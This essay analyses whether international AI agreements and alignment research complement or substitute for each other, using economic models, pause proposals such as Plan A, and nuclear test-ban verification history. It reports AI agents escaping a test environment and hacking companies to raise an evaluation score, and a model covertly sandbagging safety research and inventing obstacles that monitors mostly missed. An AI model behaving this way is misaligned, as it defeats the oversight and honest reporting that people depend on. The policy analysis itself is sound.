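# International cooperation and technical alignment: substitutes or complements?

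## What would make coordination and alignment substitutes or complements?

Technical alignment is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and to show that they do. International coordination covers agreements and joint action between countries that limit, slow, inspect or share AI development. Supporters of each hope to lower the risk from frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. More alignment research might make an agreement more or less valuable, and more or less likely. Anyone dividing money, staff or political credit between the two relies on some view of how they interact, even an unstated one. For example, a funder who believes a treaty would make alignment research redundant will spend differently from one who believes the research is useless without a treaty.

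In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote that coordination and alignment are sometimes substitutes and sometimes complements. Progress on managing competition between AI developers can lighten the burden on safety research, and vice versa. But understanding that competition better can also help safety researchers choose what to work on, and technical tools for checking compliance can make an agreement easier to reach. Dafoe is surely right, but his answer doesn't help the funder much. Errors about complements may also do more harm than errors about substitutes. Siggelkow (2002) found this in a model of firms that misjudge how their activities interact, though the result carries over to AI policy only by analogy.

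### Alignment, the race and what an agreement could restrict

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) defines intent alignment as making a system try to do what we intend, and divides the task in two. The system has to infer the intention correctly, even in conditions very unlike its training. Developers also have to give it an objective that captures what they care about, rather than something that only correlates with it. For instance, a chatbot that learns from users' ratings may learn to flatter them.

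Researchers disagree about how bad a failure could be. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are at the pessimistic end. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they argue that the field is on track to build systems far beyond human ability with little understanding of how they work and no robust way to steer them. They regard loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, as the default outcome.

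Competition makes this harder. Companies are racing each other to build the most capable model, and the United States and China are racing each other too. Dafoe's essay explains that developers who believe the winner takes all have a strong incentive to cut corners on safety. Racing by one side also encourages racing by the other. In Milgrom and Roberts's 1990 model of an arms race, a country gains more from each additional weapon when its enemy has more weapons.

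Whether a country races may depend on what it expects its rivals to do. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here for himself, illustrates this with invented numbers in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He supposes that the risk of extinction is 50% if a country rushes to superintelligence alone, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing looks better if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is patient, it adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and victory may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate, and by defecting if it doesn't. Carlsmith concedes that a government that doesn't believe in the risk may rush regardless.

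International agreements could vary in how much they restrict. At one extreme, Barnett and Scher favour a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can continue safely. Governments could enforce it largely by controlling the specialised chips needed to train AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that countries could instead impose safety rules without capping capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists even milder measures, such as shared evaluation practices and incident reporting, and notes that these work only if the relevant developers take part.

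*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists the usual reasons for going beyond national law: the chip supply chain is global, the harms cross borders, and states under competitive pressure may neglect safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the drawbacks. International rules constrain sovereignty and leave less room for regulatory experiments, and negotiations between countries with different values can take a long time.

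Cooperation between the two leading powers is limited so far. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they will exchange views on risks and benefits and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Exchanging views does not restrict either country's AI development. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wants Washington to go further and use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways of checking compliance.

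### Value, behaviour and budget

People who argue about whether alignment and coordination are complements often mean different things by the word.

In one sense, activities are complements if doing more of one increases the returns to doing more of the others. Milgrom and Roberts (1994) take this definition from the economist Francis Edgeworth in *Complementarities and Systems*. If V is the value of the outcome, a the level of alignment and c the level of coordination, then a and c are complements when the cross-derivative ∂²V/∂a∂c is positive and substitutes when it is negative. The relation is symmetric, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. So nobody can consistently hold that a treaty would make alignment research more valuable while the research makes a treaty less valuable. Someone who seems to hold both views probably means the first as a claim about marginal value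 and the second as a claim about behaviour.

Behaviour here means how people respond when alignment or coordination changes. The standard definition in price theory is of this kind: two inputs are complements if a rise in the price of one lowers the use of the other. Milgrom and Roberts show that inputs that make each other more valuable are also complements in behaviour when a single decision-maker chooses everything and no constraint forces a trade-off. Any change that favours one complement then leads to more of all of them, and each increase reinforces the rest. But no single decision-maker chooses both alignment and coordination. Researchers, executives and heads of government each act on their own incentives, and a company may respond to a safer model by taking more risk with it, which economists call risk compensation. In Carlsmith's example, if alignment research cut the risk from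 rushing alone from 50% to 12% and changed nothing else, the world would be safer at any given level of restraint, but a country with a patient rival would have much less reason to hold back.

Finally, two efforts can be substitutes in a budgetary sense, competing for the same funders, the same few hundred experts or the same hour of a minister's time, however well they work together. Milgrom and Roberts explain that if the only feasible options involve a lot of one activity and little of the other, the decision-maker must choose between them, even if they are complements.

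*Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* shows how easy it is to confuse the different meanings of "substitutes" and "complements". It argues that effective altruists, who fund much of this work, spend too much on alignment and too little on advocacy for regulation. This is a claim about budgets, but one of its reasons is that a company might not adopt an outside researcher's safeguard, because adoption takes time and effort. If so, regulation that compelled adoption would make the safeguard more valuable, and the two would be complements in value. Carlsmith supports a large effort on restraint but rejects the advice to nearly abandon technical work for it, and the disagreement between such camps is largely about budgets.

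### Two toy cases

Let a and c now be the chances that alignment and coordination succeed, and suppose for the moment that they are independent. If a good outcome requires both, then P(good) = a·c. If either suffices, the outcome is bad only when both fail, so P(good) = 1 − (1−a)(1−c). Now suppose a rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

| | Gain when c = 0.2 | Gain when c = 0.8 | Cross-derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
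| Both required | 0.02 | 0.08 | +1 (complements) |
| Either suffices | 0.08 | 0.02 | −1 (substitutes) |

If a good outcome requires both coordination and alignment, the same research success is worth four times as much in a well-coordinated world as in a poorly coordinated one. If either is enough, it is worth a quarter as much.

The case that both are required assumes that an agreement can't last forever, so someone will eventually build the dangerous system and need to know how to align it. It also assumes that an alignment solution won't help in an unrestrained race, either because developers won't use it or because they won't have time to find it. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher worries that a plan to race ahead of China may leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems. Barnett and Scher think a halt is the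 most credible way to avoid extinction, but they list among its drawbacks that it is "not a complete strategy".

For either alignment or coordination to suffice alone, alignment would have to require so few extra resources and be so dependable that everyone adopts it even in the middle of a race, or an agreement would have to prevent dangerous systems from being built for as long as necessary, perhaps indefinitely. Both conditions are hard to meet. *Ten Hard Problems* points out that a huge variety of actors would have to adopt the alignment method, and that systems which are each aligned may still interact badly. Carlsmith doubts that countries could sustain a ban for several decades, because many actors could break it, a new government could withdraw from it, and restrictions on algorithms research are hard to verify.

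But the both-required case is too strict as well. Alignment might turn out easy enough to get done without a treaty, and Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. Most of the real disagreement lies between the extremes, and a slightly richer formula covers it. Let s be the chance of a good outcome if only alignment succeeds, and t the chance if only coordination does. Suppose that success in both guarantees a good outcome and failure in both a bad one. Then

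P(good) = a·c + s·a(1−c) + t·(1−a)c,

and the cross-derivative is 1 − s − t. The efforts are complements if s and t add up to less than 1, and substitutes if they add up to more. Someone who gives alignment alone a 60% chance of being enough and coordination alone 30% should regard them as complements, though only just.

Both s and t depend on what counts as "good". Barnett and Scher worry about war between great powers and the lock-in of an authoritarian regime as well as loss of control. They rate a US government race for AI dominance as high-risk on all three counts, and solving alignment would directly remove only the loss of control. Given their list of dangers, s is therefore lower than it would be for someone who fears only misaligned AI. The time horizon also affects t, because an agreement that lasts ten years may be enough to secure a good outcome over ten years but not over a hundred.

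If coordination and alignment are substitutes, putting everything into one effort can be the right choice when returns are constant. Suppose a single budget buys a and c, the independent probabilities that alignment and coordination succeed, at the same rate, with a + c = 1. If the outcome requires both, an even split gives a 0.25 chance of success and putting everything into one gives zero. If either suffices, an even split gives 0.75 and putting everything into one gives certainty.

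Returns are rarely constant, though. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) studies a problem with the same structure as the either-suffices case. A catastrophe must get past three layers of defence (prevention, response and resilience) to cause extinction, so the probability of extinction is the product of the chances that each layer fails. The layers are substitutes, because a given absolute improvement in one is worth most when the others are weak. The paper nonetheless advises spreading a sufficiently large budget over all three, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. With a small budget, concentrating on one layer may still be best.

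Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing how many times one can halve each layer's chance of failure, which also exposes an ambiguity in the table. In the either-suffices case, raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster by a fifth whatever c is. The chance falls from 0.40 to 0.32 when c is 0.2, and from 0.10 to 0.08 when c is 0.8. In proportional terms, then, the two efforts don't interact. Expected lives depend on the absolute change, so "substitutes" is still the right word, but two people can disagree about the same model because one of them is thinking in percentages. They also leave out interactions between layers, which is a large omission for alignment and coordination, because an agreement that gives researchers more time raises a directly, and the two chances are then no longer independent.

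### Which progress, and which agreement?

The answer can also depend on the kind of alignment progress and the kind of agreement. Researchers might lower the alignment tax (the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one), speed up safety research, or produce better evidence of whether a given system is safe. Carlsmith's earlier essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* calls the last of these "risk evaluation" and distinguishes it from the ability to build safe systems. Governments might agree on a pause in frontier capability, common standards, joint research or just exchanging information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reserves "coordination" for looser arrangements, in which countries endorse shared views or pursue common goals in parallel. It gives the example of a ministerial statement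 from Seoul with signatories from 27 nations and the EU.

Lowering the alignment tax can make technical alignment and coordination either substitutes or complements, depending on where the tax starts and how far it falls. A common standard matters while the tax is high, because a developer who adopts safe methods alone loses ground to the rest. Once the tax is zero, developers have little reason to refuse those methods and the standard adds little, so progress on alignment replaces coordination. But if the tax starts so high that no government would sign a standard, lowering it to a level that is still substantial but no longer prohibitive could make a standard possible.

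Better evidence seems to complement most agreements. A safety standard needs tests, and a pause needs some way to end. Carlsmith prefers a system of restraint that applies at each level of capability, with conditions for approving the next step, to one long pause. Such a system depends on evidence throughout. The effect also depends on what the evidence shows, since a convincing demonstration that the next model is safe removes the reason to delay it.

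Less is at stake with weaker forms of coordination. A report through the US-China incident channel is more useful to a government whose researchers can diagnose the failure, and it gives those researchers a case to study. Joint research is harder to classify because it is both alignment work and coordination.

Faster research and a pause can be either complements or substitutes. Suppose researchers must complete 24 units of work before the next system is safe to build, the race leaves them 12 months, and a pause would add six. At one unit a month, they fail with or without the pause. At one and a half, they complete 18 units without the pause and 27 with it, so they succeed only if there is a pause. At two and a half, they finish in under ten months and don't need the pause. Speeding up research therefore makes the pause useful at first, and then unnecessary. Real research has no such clear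 finishing point, and the value of six more months depends on what researchers can do with them.

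## What can alignment research do with the time an agreement buys?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks extra time would have been of little use in 2023, when people were already proposing to slow AI down. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks extra time would be more useful now, because current models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. If a slowdown provided "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and developers used it to work on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

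### The case for buying time

Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei. AI progress sped up from about the summer, and he attributes this mainly to AI helping to build the next generation of AI. Then in July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that even OpenAI's Sam Altman, a leading proponent of acceleration, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace itself. But Altman wanted the time for a different purpose, to let society "harden" against the new capabilities.

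A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatories by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that AI capabilities might soon exceed anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Industry, government and society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but left open whether anyone should use them.

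In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe if companies rush to build highly capable systems before solving alignment.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies keep training models but take adequate time to align them, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Coordination would start among companies in democratic countries and extend to authoritarian governments as far as possible. He calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. Instead, he wants legislation that includes speed limits on AI improving itself, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the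 next. These waits could add up to the year or two he hopes for, but only if there are enough of them before AI reaches the dangerous level.

### Plan A, step by step

The most detailed account of what to do with the time is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group calls the scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence to 2040. The group thinks it would otherwise arrive in about 2030.

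The two governments begin by halting capabilities research and declaring their computing power to each other. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down nearly all the existing ones and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. The next section covers how well such checks would work. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the rest of the sequence in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

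Under the plan, companies start training stronger models again in the early 2030s, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. They stop in the mid-2030s, when AIs are roughly as capable as the best human experts. Methods that mostly work on today's models might mostly work on these AIs too, because they are not so different. But the plan doesn't depend on that, since it relies mainly on securely containing AIs that people don't yet trust. Alexander accepts that containment would fail against a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops short of building one.

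The AIs then do most of the alignment research. People first get what useful work they can from systems that may not be fully aligned, and use it to build systems that will do honest research. With those, they can put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a passage in which alignment has become a science by 2038, with a standard protocol for making an AI honest and ways of writing goals directly into its code. Around 2040, when people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs some of the most dangerous powers of government, such as control of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Alexander says this is for the sake of the story. If the trusted AIs said they needed until 2100, people should give them that time.

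The difficulty of the problem the pause is meant to solve is unknown, and its ten-year length was chosen because of the risks of a longer pause. The agreement might collapse, a secret project might catch up, or chips and algorithms might improve enough for anybody to train a dangerous system. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

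In a worked example, the project puts the risk of catastrophe at about 75% if development goes at full speed and about 40% under a safety-case regime, in which developers have to present a reasoned argument that a system is safe before they go ahead. Kokotajlo suggests about 15% for Plan A, a risk he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone, in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The project puts the chance that anything like Plan A happens at 5–20%.

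These figures are judgments, not based on any experiment or historical record. They also don't isolate the value of the extra time. A safety-case regime helps only if researchers can make sound safety cases or regulators are willing to wait until they can, so the fall from 75% to 40% already depends on an assumption about how productive the research will be.

### What does a month of research yield?

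Kokotajlo says in the interview that he is sure three months would not be enough to solve alignment. He thinks developers will probably have to stop and redo training runs several times on the way to superintelligence, and safety measures also take time. His main reason is that a clever misaligned AI may hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to, so researchers can't simply test for the worst failures and fix what they find. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research, but a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people.

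So how much alignment research a month produces depends heavily on whether AIs can do the work, and as of 2026 there is some evidence that they can. The Institute for Progress describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar budget of five to seven days. Two people are a small comparison group, but the gap is large.

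Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues ran a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic on ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence that AI can already do useful alignment work when somebody has defined the failure and found a way to score it. It is much weaker evidence about the hidden failures that worry Kokotajlo, because there is no score for the agents to improve.

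Choosing what to work on seems to be harder for the models. In *TASTE*, also from August, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals that experts had labelled and asked them to pick the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would average 50%, but with only 92 pairs it would often score five points higher or lower, so 60% is weak evidence of any skill. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. These are among the strongest models available, so research judgment doesn't seem to have improved along with their other abilities.

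The share of alignment research that still needs human judgment can matter more than the speed of the rest. Suppose AIs do 80% of the work in a research project a hundred times faster than people, and the other 20% still moves at human speed. A year's pause then yields just under five years of progress. If AIs could do all the work a hundred times faster, a year's pause would yield a hundred years of progress.

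The models used for alignment research also have to try to do it well. In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when researchers framed the work as capabilities research and about 10% when they framed it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, but did not find the exact cause. It thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases.

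If a whole research programme lost output at that rate, a year of pause would yield seven and a half months of work. That loss would be tolerable if people knew about it, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. A government counting on twelve months of progress might therefore lift the pause too early. Plan A anticipates this problem, which is why it puts so much weight on first getting AIs that do honest research.

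If AI doubles the speed of both alignment and capability research, alignment researchers work twice as fast but have half as long, so they get no more done. An agreement that holds back capability research while alignment work continues would let them benefit from the speedup. In this respect, automated alignment research and such an agreement look like complements.

### Would researchers need the models that a pause forbids?

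Amodei's comparison with bacteria could also count against a pause. If researchers couldn't learn much about the models of 2026 by studying the weaker models of 2023, they may not be able to learn much about superintelligence by studying today's models. Under a strict pause, they would solve the problems they could see and then have no relevant ones left to work on.

The objection has most force against a complete halt of the kind that Barnett and Scher favour. The fullest draft agreement for such a halt also comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China keep the halt in force until researchers solve the critical alignment problems, potentially for decades. Their draft would ban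 training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could still use existing models.

Scher and colleagues point out that developers have so far failed to solve much easier problems than aligning a superintelligence. Users can still talk models into giving answers that their developers tried to prevent, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users. So researchers would have plenty to do at first without stronger models. But the MIRI draft also warns that far harder problems will probably appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity couldn't recover from a failure. If that is right, researchers wouldn't encounter the hardest problems until capabilities advanced, and by then it might be too late to solve them.

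Plan A's rising ceiling is meant to get around this. Researchers work on each new level of capability before the governments allow the next one, and they get better AI assistants as they go. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post, a defender of the plan argues that a deal brings much less benefit if the parties don't advance capabilities during it or use them heavily for useful work. Plan A therefore depends on AIs that can automate AI research, while Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can do that.

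A rising ceiling is also dangerous. One commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubts that anyone could keep control of millions of AIs at the level of top human experts, and expects them to produce superintelligence within a few years whatever the rules are. A reply from the authors' side cites the monitoring of legal computing power and gives a roughly 10% chance that a secret project reaches expert level undetected before 2040. That doesn't fully answer the commenter, who was also worried about the legal AIs.

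I would expect the best speed for the ceiling to depend on which kind of alignment work turns out to matter.

Experiments on the behaviour of trained models become outdated as the models improve, so they are best suited to an agreement that lets the limit on AI capabilities rise slowly. Mathematical work on what makes a system safe needs few chips and no new models, so a complete halt in AI development would hardly slow it.

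### What happens to the chips when the pause ends?

A pause that ends badly could leave the world worse off than no pause. In Plan A, countries hold back AI software but keep building data centres. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research group Forethought, compares the growing stock of chips to firewood. Forethought worries that the chips could fuel an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software faster and faster with little human involvement.

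Its argument starts from the AI Futures Project's own estimates. The world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be about 25 (5²) times faster than without the deal. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be roughly 600 (5⁴) times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second. Companies would also have a stock of published but forbidden algorithms, which a defector could start using at once.

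A reply under *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong objects that computing power is not the only input. An experiment that takes a week to give a result would still take a week with more chips. This is a good reason to doubt the figure of 600, but even a much smaller speed-up would leave very little time to react.

How much this objection matters depends on how dangerous the race was to begin with, as Forethought points out. Suppose that finishing the alignment research before the deal collapses cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and that a collapse before then raises it to 90%. The pause is worth having if researchers have more than a 20% chance of finishing in time. Now suppose that the risk without a deal is only 10%, that finishing cuts it to 2%, and that a collapse raises it to 50%. The chance of finishing in time would then have to be more than 83%. These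 numbers are invented, but they show why the objection troubles optimists more than pessimists. In both cases, faster alignment research strengthens the case for a pause by raising the chance of finishing before a collapse.

Plan A would have each country able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal breaks down. Forethought doubts that a government would do it, since it would lose its own data centres in return and, by then, much of its economy. It leans towards starting instead with a ban on new chips and slow progress in software. Governments that began like this could still add chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy chips they already had. Having fewer chips would make a collapse of the deal less dangerous, but it would also make alignment research harder. With plenty of computing power, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, and with less of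 it they may turn to smaller ones whose reasoning people can't read.

A critic commenting on the launch post would go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. The critic estimates that rebuilding the supply chain and training cutting-edge AIs again would then take 10 to 20 years, even if everyone raced. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner a bigger advantage if few other chips existed.

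### Would anyone use the time well?

A limit on capabilities does not oblige anyone to do alignment research. The Institute for Progress wants pacing to shift staff and chips away from the riskiest automated research, and it would accept moving them either to safety and resilience or to the wider use of existing AI. A company that moved all its spare chips into serving customers would be pacing in this sense but would add nothing to alignment. There may be good economic reasons to allow that, but an agreement meant to make time for research would need to specify how much research is expected.

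Governments could waste the time too. The same critic who would dismantle the chip factories imagines an American AI institute of 200 people, 50 of whom joined because they worried about an ocean data centre's effect on fish. In this scenario, an Indian company releases a model that seems subtly cleverer than its rivals. By the time the regulators have discussed it, other companies have copied the technique, and signs that it makes models more likely to scheme take months to reach the president. The critic concludes that regulation could not slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. This scenario is hypothetical, but under Plan A, governments would have to make many decisions of this kind.

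Some supporters of a longer pause would use it to make people smarter. They argue that if alignment is too hard for today's researchers, genetic or other enhancement might produce researchers who can solve it. One of Plan A's authors thinks that substantially raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least 40 years, and that a few smarter people might just build superintelligence sooner.

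### What would a ban on capability research catch?

Limits on chips can't stop progress in algorithms, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. Their draft prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other things. The restrictions are supposed to be narrow, but alignment research and capability research often overlap.

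Some of the alignment work Kokotajlo lists could also make AI more capable. His list includes better training data, redesigned training processes and, eventually, new kinds of system that people can understand or prove things about. A training process that makes a model more honest may also make it more useful, and a new kind of system that is easier to understand might also be more capable. A regulator that banned all such research would block some of the most promising alignment work, but allowing anything with a safety purpose would give companies an obvious excuse to keep advancing capabilities.

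Other work could probably continue under the ban. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on small open models, and experiments at that scale needn't involve large training runs. Testing existing models for deception doesn't require a new algorithm. The ban would most restrict attempts to replace current methods. This is awkward for MIRI, because Scher and colleagues believe current methods are highly prone to producing misaligned agents.

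Plan A requires companies to publish their research, partly so that safety research goes better, and relies on regulators to stop companies from using the dangerous parts. One commenter on the plan would instead ban researchers from sharing any advances in machine learning, because free exchange has driven so much of the field's progress. A Plan A author replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases.

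### How would an agreement end?

If a pause is meant to give researchers time, the parties need a way to decide when the researchers have had long enough. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its aim. Their exit terms mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early. An AI agreement would be unusual because most people who propose limits on AI expect to lift them.

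Finke distinguishes a termination condition, which ends an agreement, from a relaxation condition, which only raises the limit on computing power. Plan A's ceiling would need a long series of relaxation conditions. A good condition should track the real risk, leave countries some control over their own affairs, be easy to verify and have worked before, in roughly that order of importance. These aims conflict. Anyone can check whether ten years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Progress in alignment is much closer to what the parties care about, but it is also much harder to check.

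The parties to an agreement could ask a council of experts whether alignment progress has reduced the risk enough to relax the limit. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Finke warns that governments may weigh the risks differently from the council and resent being bound by it. Judging progress may also be difficult, since *TASTE* estimates that humans agree with expert labels only 77% of the time even on which of two research proposals is better. Alternatively, the parties could list particular problems in advance, such as finding a method for proving that an AI meets a safety requirement, and relax the limit when someone solves them. A list is easier to check than a consensus, but researchers might solve every problem on it and then find that it omitted an important one.

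Companies that stand to profit from the end of a pause will try to meet the condition for ending it, whether or not doing so makes AI safer, and other groups may try to prolong the pause after the danger has passed. A fixed expiry date has a similar weakness, because developers who expected the date to hold could spend the pause preparing to speed up development as soon as it ended.

Finke recommends putting off the hardest decision, which is when development could safely resume. The agreement would run for a fixed period, and at the start the parties would set up a new organisation to work out the conditions for resuming. The organisation would announce them at the end of the period, when people should know more about alignment than they do now. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases that figure on the fastest construction of a frontier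 data centre so far, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. Four months is short by the standards of other treaties, and barely longer than the three months that Kokotajlo thinks is nowhere near enough. If a major power gave notice, researchers would have to manage with whatever they had already finished.

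## How do verification tools make an agreement possible?

A notice period only protects the parties from a country that announces it is leaving. A government could also stay in the agreement and break it in secret. Two rivals may race even though both would rather hold back, because neither can tell what the other is doing. Shlomit Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust, as long as each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

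The more dangerous a race is, the less confident a government needs to be that its rival is holding back. Carlsmith's invented figures put the risk of extinction at 50% from rushing and 10% if both countries hold back. Suppose that a government sees losing the race as no better than extinction, and that rushing gives it a 50% chance of a good outcome whatever its rival does. Holding back gives it a 90% chance of a good outcome if its rival also holds back, and none otherwise, so it should hold back if it is more than about 56% sure that its rival is doing the same. If alignment research cut the risk from rushing to 12%, it would have to be more than about 98% sure. Checks that satisfy a government that fears the race could therefore be much too weak for one that expects to win it safely.

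Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, work out how good the checks have to be. In their model, one state can arm in secret and another tries to catch it. In each period, a secret programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the other state detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal is possible if

[λ + τ(1−λ)]·S ≥ λG − k,

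where S is what the deal saves the two states by sparing them an arms race or a war, and G is what the cheater gains if the programme succeeds. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most that the cheater can lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating comes to light. Success counts as coming to light, because a state with a new weapon has every reason to show it.

With λ at 10%, k at 0.5, G at 20 and S at 4, the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least 31% per period, which is far from certainty. If S is only 2, the chance has to be at least 72%. Alignment progress that made the race less dangerous would lower S and so raise the required chance of detection.

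Not every agreement needs strong checks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents. A government that kept quiet about an incident would gain much less than one that secretly trained a stronger model during a pause.

### The nuclear test ban

The nuclear test ban is the best-known case of scientists trying to make a treaty checkable before diplomats had agreed on it. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to discuss how to detect secret tests. Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes the meeting as really one between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts concluded that a network of control posts would work, with inspectors visiting the site of any event the posts couldn't identify. Treaty negotiations opened on 31 October.

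Underground tests were the hard part of verifying a nuclear test ban. A test in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris, but the main evidence of an underground test is a tremor, and earthquakes cause tremors too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes experts' estimate that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on land would look the same as a deep explosion of about five kilotons, roughly a quarter to a third the size of the bombs used in 1945.

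Even for this estimate, the experts had seismic records from only one underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in September 1957. When American scientists analysed a new series of tests in late 1958, they found that the Geneva conclusions about underground explosions needed substantial revision. The White House published these unwelcome findings in January 1959, a little over two months into the negotiations.

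The dispute then turned to how many suspicious events inspectors could visit. After almost ten months of talks, Senator Hubert Humphrey (1959) told the US Senate that the number of inspections was the only important issue still unsettled. An article of the time in the Caltech magazine Engineering and Science reported that the negotiators had settled less contentious points, such as the inspection teams' membership and immunities. Its author saw no way forward if the Soviet Union insisted on only two or three inspections a year. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was still offering two or three, and the United States wanted seven.

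Better instruments can make up for inspections that a government refuses to allow. The Americans demanded seven inspections a year, and the Soviets offered three. Suppose that the instruments left 20 unexplained events a year on Soviet territory, and that one of them was a secret test. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 15% chance of finding it, less than half the 35% chance with seven. If better seismographs cut the unexplained events from 20 to five, three inspections would have a 60% chance. The Soviet offer would then have given the Americans more assurance than seven inspections did with the older instruments.

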